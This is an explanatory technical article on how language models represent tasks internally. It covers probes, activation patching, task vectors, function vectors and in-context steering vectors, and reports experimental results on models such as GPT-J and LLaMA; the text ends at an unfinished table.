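# Context vectors, task vectors and emergent world representations in language models

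## Reading and changing what a language model holds inside

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights only to make the real next piece more probable. Researchers have nevertheless found that some of the numbers a trained model computes while making a prediction represent more than the next word. A context vector is a single list of numbers that represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Emergent world representations are internal states that encode the position on a game board, the location of a city or the date of an event. They are called emergent because nobody designed them or trained for them directly.

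Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, posed the question behind much of this research. They asked whether a network that predicts text well has only memorised surface statistics, a long list of correlations with no model of what produces them, or relies on an internal representation of the process behind the text. This matters in practice because correlations picked up in training can fail on unfamiliar input. The question is still open, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the choice between "stochastic parrots" (a sceptical name for systems that only recombine likely word sequences) and emergent world models as central to the field.

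### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. The vector carried through the layers is called the hidden state or residual stream.

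Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each position up to the current one, mixes what it finds there according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

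h_l = h_(l-1) + m_l + Σ_j a_lj

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l, m_l is the output of that layer's MLP, and a_lj is the output of its j-th attention head. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that appears in many of these experiments, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Its final hidden state is therefore the starting vector of the token plus 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs. A last step converts that sum into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

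Every component adds to the stream, so a head in an early layer can write information that a component many layers later can read. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the stream to an addressable memory, in which each head reads from and writes to small subspaces. The additive stream also makes experiments easy, because a researcher can add their own vector at any layer and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

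In-context learning shows why the hidden state is a natural place to look for a task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of a model that receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and continues with "Yellow". If the next prompt pairs French words with English ones, the same model translates. Its weights don't change between prompts, so whatever it extracted from the two fruit examples must lie in its activations, the numbers it computes during that run. The model makes its prediction at the final arrow, so by the last layer the hidden state there has to reflect both the task (name the colour) and the query (corn). From a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the query ("Corn →"), the model cannot tell that the user wants a colour.

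### Probes and what they miss

The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural or which piece is on a square. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. A linear probe has the form softmax(Wx), where x is the activation vector, the matrix W gives one score per possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on activations that were not used to train it.

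A flexible probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't represent the property, because the probe can compute the property itself from raw traces of the input. Careful studies therefore run the same probe on a network with random weights, or on shuffled labels, and count only the accuracy above that baseline. Even a result that survives these controls doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the information. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, a good enough instrument might recover a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond, yet the pond does not represent the word.

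Philosophical accounts of representation, as Millière and Buckner summarise them, require an activation pattern to carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Ordinary probing addresses only the first condition, and testing the second requires intervening on the activations.

### Patching, steering and linear directions

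Patching means replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. A second run, on "The capital of Germany is", normally produces "Berlin". The researcher repeats this second run but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on. The researcher can find the components that matter by testing them one at a time. Steering is a milder variant in which the researcher adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing an activation.

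A toy model shows how these methods and a probe can give different results. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model has to continue "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". The state is (−2, −1) after "The key" and (2, 1) after "The keys". The remaining layers compute a score s = 2h₁ and give "are" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is about 0.02 after "The key", where s = −4, and about 0.98 after "The keys", where s = 4.

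Probes on h₁ and h₂ each separate singular from plural without error. If we patch h₂ from the plural run into the run on "The key", the state becomes (−2, 1) and the probe on h₂ classifies it as plural, but the probability of "are" stays at 0.02. Patching h₁ instead gives (2, −1) and raises the probability to 0.98. Steering gives the same result: adding (4, 0) to the singular state changes the verb, while adding (0, 2) has no effect. Steering with the full difference between the two states, (4, 2), also changes the verb but doesn't show which component caused the change.

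The toy example also shows a weakness of interventions, because neither prompt produces the artificial state (2, −1). In a real network, such a state may disturb the computation in ways that have little to do with the property under study. A change in output is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the output should change in the particular way the hypothesis predicts.

Grammatical number in this toy example has a linear representation, meaning that it varies along a direction in activation space. A linear probe can therefore read it, and adding a vector along that direction can change it. A property can also be represented nonlinearly. Suppose that a property holds at the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fails at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so no linear probe classifies all four states correctly. A nonlinear probe can do so by computing ReLU(h₁ + h₂) +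 ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), which equals 2 where the property holds and 0 where it fails. Steering with a fixed vector is also unreliable here, because the same vector can have opposite effects. Adding (2, 0) moves (−1, −1) to (1, −1), which switches the property off, but it moves (−1, 1) to (1, 1), which switches the property on.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions. If this is right, much of interpreting a network becomes simple vector arithmetic. Millière and Buckner caution that even when researchers find a linear code for some information, the network may also use information that it encodes nonlinearly.

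### What "world model" can mean

The phrase "world model" comes from several fields with different standards. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, while a reinforcement learning specialist asks whether it improves performance on a task. The survey's core definition is a system that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action.

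Saying that a language model has a world model can mean three things, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is that a probe can decode from the model the state of the world that the text describes. A stronger claim is that the model uses its representation of this state, so that changing the representation changes the predictions to match. The strongest is that the represented state is complete and consistent, and that the model also represents the rules by which it changes. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the prevailing conception in terms close to the strongest claim, as representations that track objects, their states and the rules of change. It is useful to reserve the term "world representation" for an internal state that mirrors the world described, and "world model" for such a state together with its rules, where the model uses both for its predictions.

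Evidence for a weaker claim about a model's representations does not establish a stronger one. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Lepori and colleagues argued in 2026 that representations a model forms from its prompt may not be accessible for later predictions, which would mean that information can be decoded from a model that does not use it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* argues that transformers can encode game states or coordinates and still fail at the harder task of tracking a state through several steps.

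Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the first claim a formal definition. The world W produces the network's input through an observation function α, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. A world model M is a simplified picture of W, which a modelling function φ produces. The activations contain M if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers it from them:

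φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the network partway, and then applying the probe. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. W is the world of reviewers and their emotions, M is the sentiment, g reads that neuron, and φ is a human labeller's judgement.

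The definition deliberately omits the effects of actions, so it requires less than the strongest claim, which includes rules of change. But it is strict in requiring more than good behaviour. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that the table contains a model of the game. The three researchers call a world model learned only if no equally simple function can recover M from the raw input. Word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear models of social and geographic relations, so a probe that finds such relations inside a network may have found only what was already in the network's input.

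### Early tests on chess, colour and direction

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested without a probe whether a language model tracks the board. They trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 200,000 chess games. Each move in the notation consists of a starting and an ending square, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. If the prompt ends after "f1", a legal next token must be a square that this piece can reach, which requires some record of where the pieces stand. The model's top answer was legal in 97.7% of cases, compared with 74.0% for a model trained on 15,000 games. These figures measure only the model's behaviour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied how a network represents the board internally, using the simpler game of Othello.

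Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding*, tested whether models trained only on ordinary text capture the structure of colour perception. They fitted linear maps from the models' vectors for colour words to CIELAB, a space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They scored each map by how much more variance it explained for the real colours than for shuffled ones. With colour words in controlled sentences, the best layer of BERT, a widely used model of the time, scored 0.76, while simple co-occurrence statistics for the same words scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The gap was wider under a second method, which compares the pattern of similarities among colours. Text evidently contains a good deal of the structure of colour perception, and on the linear test the model added little to what co-occurrence statistics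 provide.

Patel and Pavlick used in-context learning for a test of the same kind in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). Their prompts showed small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word such as "left", and then asked for the label of a new grid. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right spatial word 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six candidates. The GPT-2 models, the largest of which was about a hundredth of that size, did no better than guessing. To rule out memorised pairings, Patel and Pavlick swapped the labels systematically, so that "left" stood for right but the relations between the words stayed the same. Accuracy was 44% with the swapped labels and fell to 16% when labels were assigned at random. When the prompt left out some of the spatial words, GPT-3 named them correctly in 28% of cases, a modest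 score but about double that of the random assignment.

### Several vectors with similar names

In the recurrent translation models of the mid-2010s, a "context vector" was a summary of the source sentence, which the network used to compute the words of the translation. For in-context learning, it is a convenient umbrella term for any single activation vector computed from a prompt that encodes what the prompt's examples demonstrate.

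The term covers three constructions. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is the hidden state at the last prompt token in one middle layer. They patch it into a run on a prompt without examples, and the model then performs the task. Todd and colleagues build a function vector from the few attention heads with the largest causal effect. They average each head's output over many prompts for one task, sum the averages, and add the result to the hidden state. The in-context vector of Liu and colleagues is a steering direction computed from the differences between activations on pairs of examples, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not, as *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) explains.

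Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues coined "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a different kind of object, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task. Adding a multiple of τ to the weights strengthens the model's skill at the task, and subtracting it weakens that skill. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss in general prediction. Hendel and colleagues reused the name and acknowledge in a footnote that they are giving it a second meaning. A weight-space task vector has one entry for every parameter, often billions, and changes the model's response to any input. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues has a few thousand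 entries, comes from running the model once on a prompt without any training, and affects only the run into which a researcher patches it.

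## Task vectors: the examples in a prompt reduced to one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues argue that on simple tasks, to a good approximation, a language model first reduces the examples in its prompt to a compact description of the task, which fits in a single hidden state, and then applies that description to the new case. If a model is given the colours of an apple and a lime and answers "Yellow" for corn, the answer alone doesn't show whether it worked this way. It might instead have compared corn with each example, like a nearest-neighbour method, which keeps all its training data and answers a new case from the most similar old ones.

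They borrow the idea of a hypothesis class from statistical learning theory. A hypothesis class is a family of functions h(x; θ) that share one form and differ only in their parameters θ. For linear classifiers the form is h(x; θ) = θ · x. Learning means choosing the θ that fits the training data, and after that the classifier no longer needs the data. Let T be the transformer, S the examples in the prompt and x the query. The claim is then

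T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The left side is the model's output on the whole prompt. On the right, A is a "learning algorithm" that turns the examples into the task vector, θ = A(S), and f is a rule that computes the answer from x and θ. Hendel and colleagues locate A in the first L layers at the position of the final arrow, and f in the later layers. In the fruit prompt, θ would encode something like "name the colour".

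The equation requires that θ not depend on the query and that f depend on the examples only through θ. A transformer's architecture guarantees neither condition, because the attention heads in every layer can draw on all earlier positions. The early layers can mix information about the query, corn, into the state at the arrow, and the later layers can still attend to the apple and lime examples.

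### Separating the examples from the query

The experiment removes each of these dependences with a separate run of the model.

1. The researcher replaces the real query with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and runs the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. The researcher stores the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ. It may contain traces of the plum, but it can't depend on corn, which was not in the prompt.
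3. The model then runs on "Corn →" alone. At layer L the researcher overwrites the state at the arrow with θ. The prompt contains no examples, so the later layers can use them only through θ.
4. The remaining layers run as usual and produce the answer. Information about corn reaches the arrow through their attention heads, which can still draw on the position of "Corn".

The token after "Corn" could be anything, since the patch overwrites its state. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the query out of θ more directly, by blocking attention from the arrow to the query, but accuracy was poor.

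The procedure does not specify the layer L from which the task vector is taken. "In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tests different layers on a development set, which is data reserved for such choices, and uses the layer with the highest accuracy. If L is too low, the early layers have presumably not yet gathered information about the task at the arrow, and if it is too high, few layers remain to apply the task to the query. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, which was similar in all the LLaMA models, although the smallest has 32 layers and the largest 60.

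### Eighteen tasks on seven models

The test covered 18 tasks in four categories. Six are algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last item of a list. Four are translations of single words between English and French or Spanish. Four are linguistic, such as turning a verb into its past tense or an adjective into its opposite, and four need factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country. Every answer is a single token. The models were GPT-J, LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. All are open models, so researchers can run and patch them.

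Hendel and colleagues measured accuracy with the examples in the prompt, with only the query, and with the query plus the patched vector. The vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples, while accuracy with the query alone was 10 to 20%. The scores of LLaMA 13B show how much these results vary between tasks.

| Task (LLaMA 13B) | Query only | Query and task vector | Examples in the prompt |
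|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Lower case to upper case | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

The upper-case task is the clearest success. The model never capitalises the letter without examples, but patching in one vector of 5,120 numbers makes it do so 94% of the time. The list task is much weaker evidence because the model mostly repeats the first item anyway. LLaMA 30B does so 96% of the time without examples.

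The vector sometimes does much worse than the examples. Pythia 2.8B scores 26% with the vector and 76% with the examples when translating English to Spanish, and 28% and 60% for English to French. The same model loses little when translating Spanish to English (76% against 82%). In a few cases the vector does better than the examples. On the next-letter task, Pythia 12B scores 96% with the vector and 76% with the examples, and GPT-J scores 100% and 86%. So the equation is an approximation that holds well for many of these tasks and poorly for some, and this also depends on the model.

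### When the vector and the examples disagree

These scores show that θ alone is enough for most of the accuracy, but not that the later layers rely on it in an ordinary run, where the examples are still in the prompt. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of a task A and patched in, at the arrow, the vector of a task B that takes the same kind of input. For example, the prompt might pair each letter with the next one while the patched vector is the one for upper case. If the query is "d", the correct answer is "e" for task A and "D" for task B.

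| Examples in the prompt (task A) | Patched vector (task B) | Accuracy on A without the patch | Accuracy on B with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 96% | 95% |

In all three pairs, the model mostly performed the vector's task rather than the one shown in the examples. This is better evidence than the first experiment, because the later layers had full access to the examples and could have used them. Disrupting the computation can't by itself explain the result, since that would lower accuracy on task A without producing correct answers to task B.

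Three pairs of tasks are a small sample, though, and Hendel and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining answers followed task A. Accuracy on task B was somewhat low for two pairs. They attribute this mainly to the general loss of accuracy from patching, but say the examples may also have interfered. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model makes some direct use of the examples in an ordinary run.

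### Clusters and words

If θ represents the task, it should change little when the examples or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors for each task on LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category tended to lie near each other. Because t-SNE can distort distances, their direct measurements are more reliable evidence. These showed that vectors were closer together within a task than between tasks. The clustering also largely resolves the concern about traces of the dummy query, since vectors dominated by their different queries would not cluster by task.

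Hendel and colleagues also applied the transformer's last step, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, to the task vectors, which are hidden states from a middle layer. On LLaMA 13B, the vector for translating French to English gave a high probability to "English" and "translate", the vector for finding the previous letter to "alphabet" and "preceding", and the vector for naming capitals to "capital" and "cities". None of these words had appeared in the prompts. They take this as evidence that θ carries meaningful information about the task.

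The projection is the weakest part of the paper's evidence. For French to English, the list begins with "Mason", "gram", "immer" and "Santi", and only a few of its words have a visible connection with translation. The other models give different results. On GPT-J, the vector for capitals yields "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Tokyo", and the vector for gerunds yields "getting", "storing" and "working". These words are possible answers, but none of them describes the task. For French to English, GPT-J's list consists of common words such as "other", "name" and "true", yet the vector reaches 66% accuracy, compared with 76% when the model is given examples. The projection doesn't show what makes the vector effective in that case.

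### How far the result extends

Hendel and colleagues state three limits of their work. They tested only simple tasks, and a single vector may not be enough for harder ones that in-context learning can also handle, such as arithmetic reasoning. The answers are all one token long. They also don't explain how the model's weights form θ or how the later layers use it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues later proposed in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt, which would limit the mappings it can represent.

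Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* that the method also needs a separator between input and output, such as the arrow, because the researcher takes the vector from that token's position. Prompts in research on numerical functions usually just alternate inputs and outputs, so they have no such position.

Task vectors helped much less in a test on more realistic material. *Implicit In-context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on nine text classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and detecting hate speech, usually with five examples per class. Average accuracy was 58.1% with the query alone, 66.2% with the task vector and 76.4% with the examples in the prompt. The vector closed about 44% of the gap between no examples and examples, compared with about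 90% for LLaMA 13B on the 18 simple tasks.

Results again varied widely around the average. In sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, the vector raised accuracy from 72.0% to 89.5%, close to the 96.6% with examples. On the five-grade sentiment task it did not help (26.0%, against 27.0% without it). Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which averages the attention and MLP outputs over the examples, blends them in at every layer with trained weights, and reached 75.1%. Methods often do worse in a competitor's tests than in their inventors' own. But Li and colleagues did select the task vector's layer on separate data for each task, as the original procedure requires. The results suggest that the 80 to 90% figure applies to short, clean mappings between single words or letters, and that one patched state carries less of what a model gets from whole labeled sentences.

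### In-context vectors: a direction from paired examples

Liu, Ye and colleagues, in *In-Context Vectors* (2023), also replaced the examples in a prompt with a vector, but mainly to control a model's style and behaviour without a long prompt. In each of their example pairs (x_i, y_i), only y_i has the desired quality. For example, x_i might be a toxic sentence and y_i a polite version of it.

According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they run the model on x_i and y_i separately and join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector for each text. Writing H(x_i) and H(y_i) for these long vectors, each pair gives a difference

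d_i = H(y_i) − H(x_i)

The in-context vector v is the first principal component of the differences, meaning the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible. To use it, the researcher cuts v back into one piece v_l for each layer l and adds it to the hidden state there:

h_l → h_l + λ v_l

The number λ sets the strength. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* describes the method as adding the vectors at every layer and every token position. It also found that the vectors steer less well when added at only a few layers, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding.

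The subtraction removes what the two texts of a pair have in common. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for a sentence's topic and the second for its tone, with negative values for rudeness. One pair has the states (3, −1) and (3, 1), and another has (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). Both differences are (0, 2) because the topic cancels out, so the direction is (0, 1). Adding it with strength 2 to the state of a new rude sentence, (1, −1), gives (1, 1), a polite sentence on the same topic. Replacing that state with a stored one, such as (3, 1), would also have changed the topic. This is why Liu and colleagues can apply their vector at every position of a text, while the task vector of Hendel and colleagues works only at the arrow, where the state it replaces contains no information needed for the answer.

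In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a task vector has 4,096 entries, while an in-context vector has 131,072 because it has 4,096 for each of the 32 layers. More importantly, the vectors differ in what they can reveal about in-context learning. The model itself computes θ while it processes a prompt full of examples. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the model never receives the pairs together in one prompt, so it doesn't have to infer a task, and the researcher obtains the direction afterwards by subtraction. An effective in-context vector shows that the model's activations contain a direction that corresponds to the desired change, but not that the model uses this direction when it learns from examples in a prompt.

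Liu and colleagues tested the method on formatting, such as capitalising first letters, and on detoxification, where they added the instruction "Paraphrase:" to encourage the model to reword the sentence. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* ran similar tests without that instruction. With the best in-context vector, a safety classifier accepted 96.2% of Llama 2 7B's outputs, up from 67.2%. On the chat version, the vector raised the share of positive continuations of negative reviews from 23.8% to 86.5%.

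These gains came with a loss of fluency. A measure of the variety of word sequences fell from 3.49 to 2.74 in the first task and from 3.52 to 2.37 in the second, so the text became more repetitive. A related model, Pythia 6.9B, answered one rude sentence with only the letter "A" and a colon, repeated line after line. Such an answer contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag, so the study excluded the most repetitive outputs from the accuracy scores. Pairs in Liu and colleagues' original format preserved fluency better but steered less strongly.

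In-context vectors did worse on tasks that require one exact answer. With pairs in the original format, the in-context vector for capitalisation scored 25.9%, slightly below the 28.8% the model scored without it. The score rose to 66.5% when the negative text of each pair contained a random answer instead of the right one. A function vector, which Todd and colleagues build from attention heads, scored 97.1%. On Li and colleagues' nine classification tasks, an adapted in-context vector averaged 64.4%, slightly below the task vector, even though they tuned the in-context vector's strength by hand for each task and reported the best result.

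In-context vectors did worst on numerical functions. Saglam and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 9.5 million parameters, trained only on prompts containing inputs and outputs of such functions, up to a certain length. The model's predictions break down on longer prompts, and a vector that encodes the function should restore them. Neither in-context vectors nor function vectors did so for linear functions, sparse linear functions or small neural networks. The test is severe, because the model was never trained on those later positions and may fail there for reasons that no task vector could repair. But *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports a consistent result with small models trained from scratch. When the principal direction was computed from the joined states of all layers, as Liu and colleagues do, performance was close to random guessing. The same kind of direction did carry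 some information about the task when it was computed from the states of a single layer.

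## Function vectors: the attention heads that carry a task

The task vector of Hendel and colleagues contains everything the model has written at the last position up to a chosen layer, including information unrelated to the task, and it doesn't show which components contributed the task-related part. Todd and colleagues instead searched for the attention heads that bring information about the task to the last token.

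The researchers first tried a cruder test. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the hidden state while the model processed a new word without examples. When they did this at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym in 24.3% of cases. The hidden state evidently contains some information about the task, and the researchers then looked for attention heads that carry it in a purer form. They considered only attention heads because no other component can move information from the examples to the last position.

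### A causal score for every head

The method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one intermediate component. Let a_lj(p) be the output of head j in layer l at the last token of prompt p, and let P_t be a set of prompts that demonstrate task t. The first step is to average the head's output over these prompts:

ā_lj(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ_(p in P_t) a_lj(p)

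Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples. Since the words differ from prompt to prompt, the average mainly keeps what the prompts have in common.

The second step needs prompts from which the model can't easily infer the task. Todd and colleagues made them by shuffling the outputs among the examples, so that each input stands next to a wrong answer. A shuffled prompt p̃ has the same format and vocabulary as a proper one, but its pairs no longer follow the rule. The model runs on p̃ twice, once normally and once with a single head's output replaced by ā_lj(t). The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

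CIE(a_lj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after the prompt p̃. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this gain over the set P̃_t of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set T of all tasks:

AIE(a_lj) = (1/|T|) Σ_(t in T) (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_(p̃ in P̃_t) CIE(a_lj | p̃)

For GPT-J the average covered 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. The ten heads with the highest AIE form the set A, and the function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

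v_t = Σ_(a_lj in A) ā_lj(t)

The set A is the same for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ. In GPT-J, it contains ten heads, about 2% of the total. On most tasks, adding heads beyond roughly ten didn't help. Todd and colleagues used more heads for larger models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. Most of the selected heads are in the early-middle and middle layers, and from the last token they attend mainly to the example outputs in the prompt.

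To use the vector, the researcher adds v_t to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). One of the ten heads is in layer 24, so its output enters the residual stream much earlier than it normally would. Todd and colleagues therefore also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. Without examples in the prompt, this worked about as well on most tasks, but worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

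### The steps on one antonym

Suppose a proper prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, fast → slow, early →", which the model continues with "late". A shuffled version is "hot → slow, big → cold, fast → small, early →". The probabilities that follow are invented.

1. On the shuffled prompt, the model gives "late" a probability of 0.10.
2. The researcher replaces the output of head A with its average over proper antonym prompts, and the probability rises to 0.16. The CIE of head A on this prompt is 0.06. The same replacement for head B gives 0.11, so its CIE is 0.01.
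3. On a second shuffled prompt, with the query "open", the probability of "closed" is 0.20. Head A raises it to 0.24 and head B lowers it to 0.19. Over the two antonym prompts, head A averages 0.05 and head B averages 0.
4. On a second task, naming capitals, the two heads average 0.03 and 0.01. The AIE is then 0.04 for head A and 0.005 for head B.
5. Head A ranks among the top ten and head B does not. The researcher adds up the average antonym outputs of the ten selected heads to get the function vector for antonyms.
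6. The model now runs on "early →" alone, where "late" has a probability of 0.01. Adding the vector raises this to 0.45 and makes "late" the most probable answer.

The invented score for head A is realistic, since the highest AIE of any head in GPT-J was about 0.053. With effects this small, no single head restores the task, and the vector's effect depends on several heads together.

### Accuracy with and without the vector

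The main test used six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. Todd and colleagues added the vector to prompts with shuffled examples and to prompts with only the query.

| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | Query only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
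| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains ten proper examples. So the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of those queries that it also answers correctly with the vector, not its accuracy on all words. When Todd and colleagues dropped this filter for GPT-J, the results fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

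The query-only column shows results for the harder test. Shuffled examples still contain the format and the kind of word that should follow, and GPT-J gets 39.1% right from them without any intervention. Adding the average hidden state works well in that setting, but scores only 9.5% without examples. That isn't a fair score for the method of Hendel and colleagues, because they overwrite the state at the arrow and choose the best layer, while Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing state.

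On 34 further tasks, the function vector reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B with only the query in the prompt. In GPT-J, it had little effect on finding synonyms, judging sentiment, naming an athlete's sport or making a first letter lower case.

The vector also works in prompts that look different from those it came from. Todd and colleagues extracted it from prompts in a question-and-answer format and tested it on GPT-J in 20 other formats. When the prompt contained only the query, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with large differences between formats. They also tested ordinary sentences. After text of the form "The word X means", GPT-J produced an antonym of X within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. With the French vector, it explained "daily" as "tous les jours".

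The choice of sentence matters too. The French vector reached 51.2% in the sentence about a word's meaning, but only 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually". The model sometimes kept writing in French after the translated word, and Todd and colleagues infer that the vector had captured more than the one-word task. But in these tests they added the vector again at every new token, which could also explain the continued French.

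### Why the late layers matter

Adding the vector works best in the early and middle layers. The effect drops sharply, almost to zero, about two thirds of the way through the network, which in Llama 2 70B is after layer 48 of 80. If the vector directly made the answer words more likely, adding it near the end should work at least as well, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the final step. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers, which produces the answer.

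Growth in the residual stream may explain part of the loss. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, note that the stream typically grows in size with depth, so a vector of fixed length should have less effect in later layers. But steady growth would make the effect fade gradually, and the measured drop is abrupt.

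Antonyms give another reason to think that function vectors do more than add a constant offset to a word's embedding (the vector that stands for the word). In some word embeddings, adding such an offset to one word gives a related word, as from a country to its capital. This can't work for antonyms, because if hot + a = cold and cold + a = hot, then 2a = 0, and the offset does nothing. Yet a single function vector produces antonyms in both directions. The vector for the next item in a sequence likewise makes GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December", where the sequence starts again.

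The vector's effect on the model's probabilities also depends on the query. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to a prompt about South Africa, the log probability of "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, while that of "London" rose by only 1.3. A vector that merely favoured the names of capitals would not single out Pretoria. This fits Hendel and colleagues' view that the later layers apply the task to the query.

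### Adding and subtracting functions

If function vectors represent tasks by parts, arithmetic on them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", First-Capital returns "Rome", and Last-Copy returns "France". They computed a vector for a fourth task, which should return "Paris":

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

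If each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item (first or last) and a part that determines what to do with it (copy or capital), the right side is (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which leaves last + capital. The table compares this composed vector with ordinary prompting and with a vector taken directly from prompts for the combined task. It counts all queries, including those the model gets wrong in context.

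| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, direct vector | GPT-J, composed vector | Llama 2 13B, composed vector | Llama 2 70B, composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
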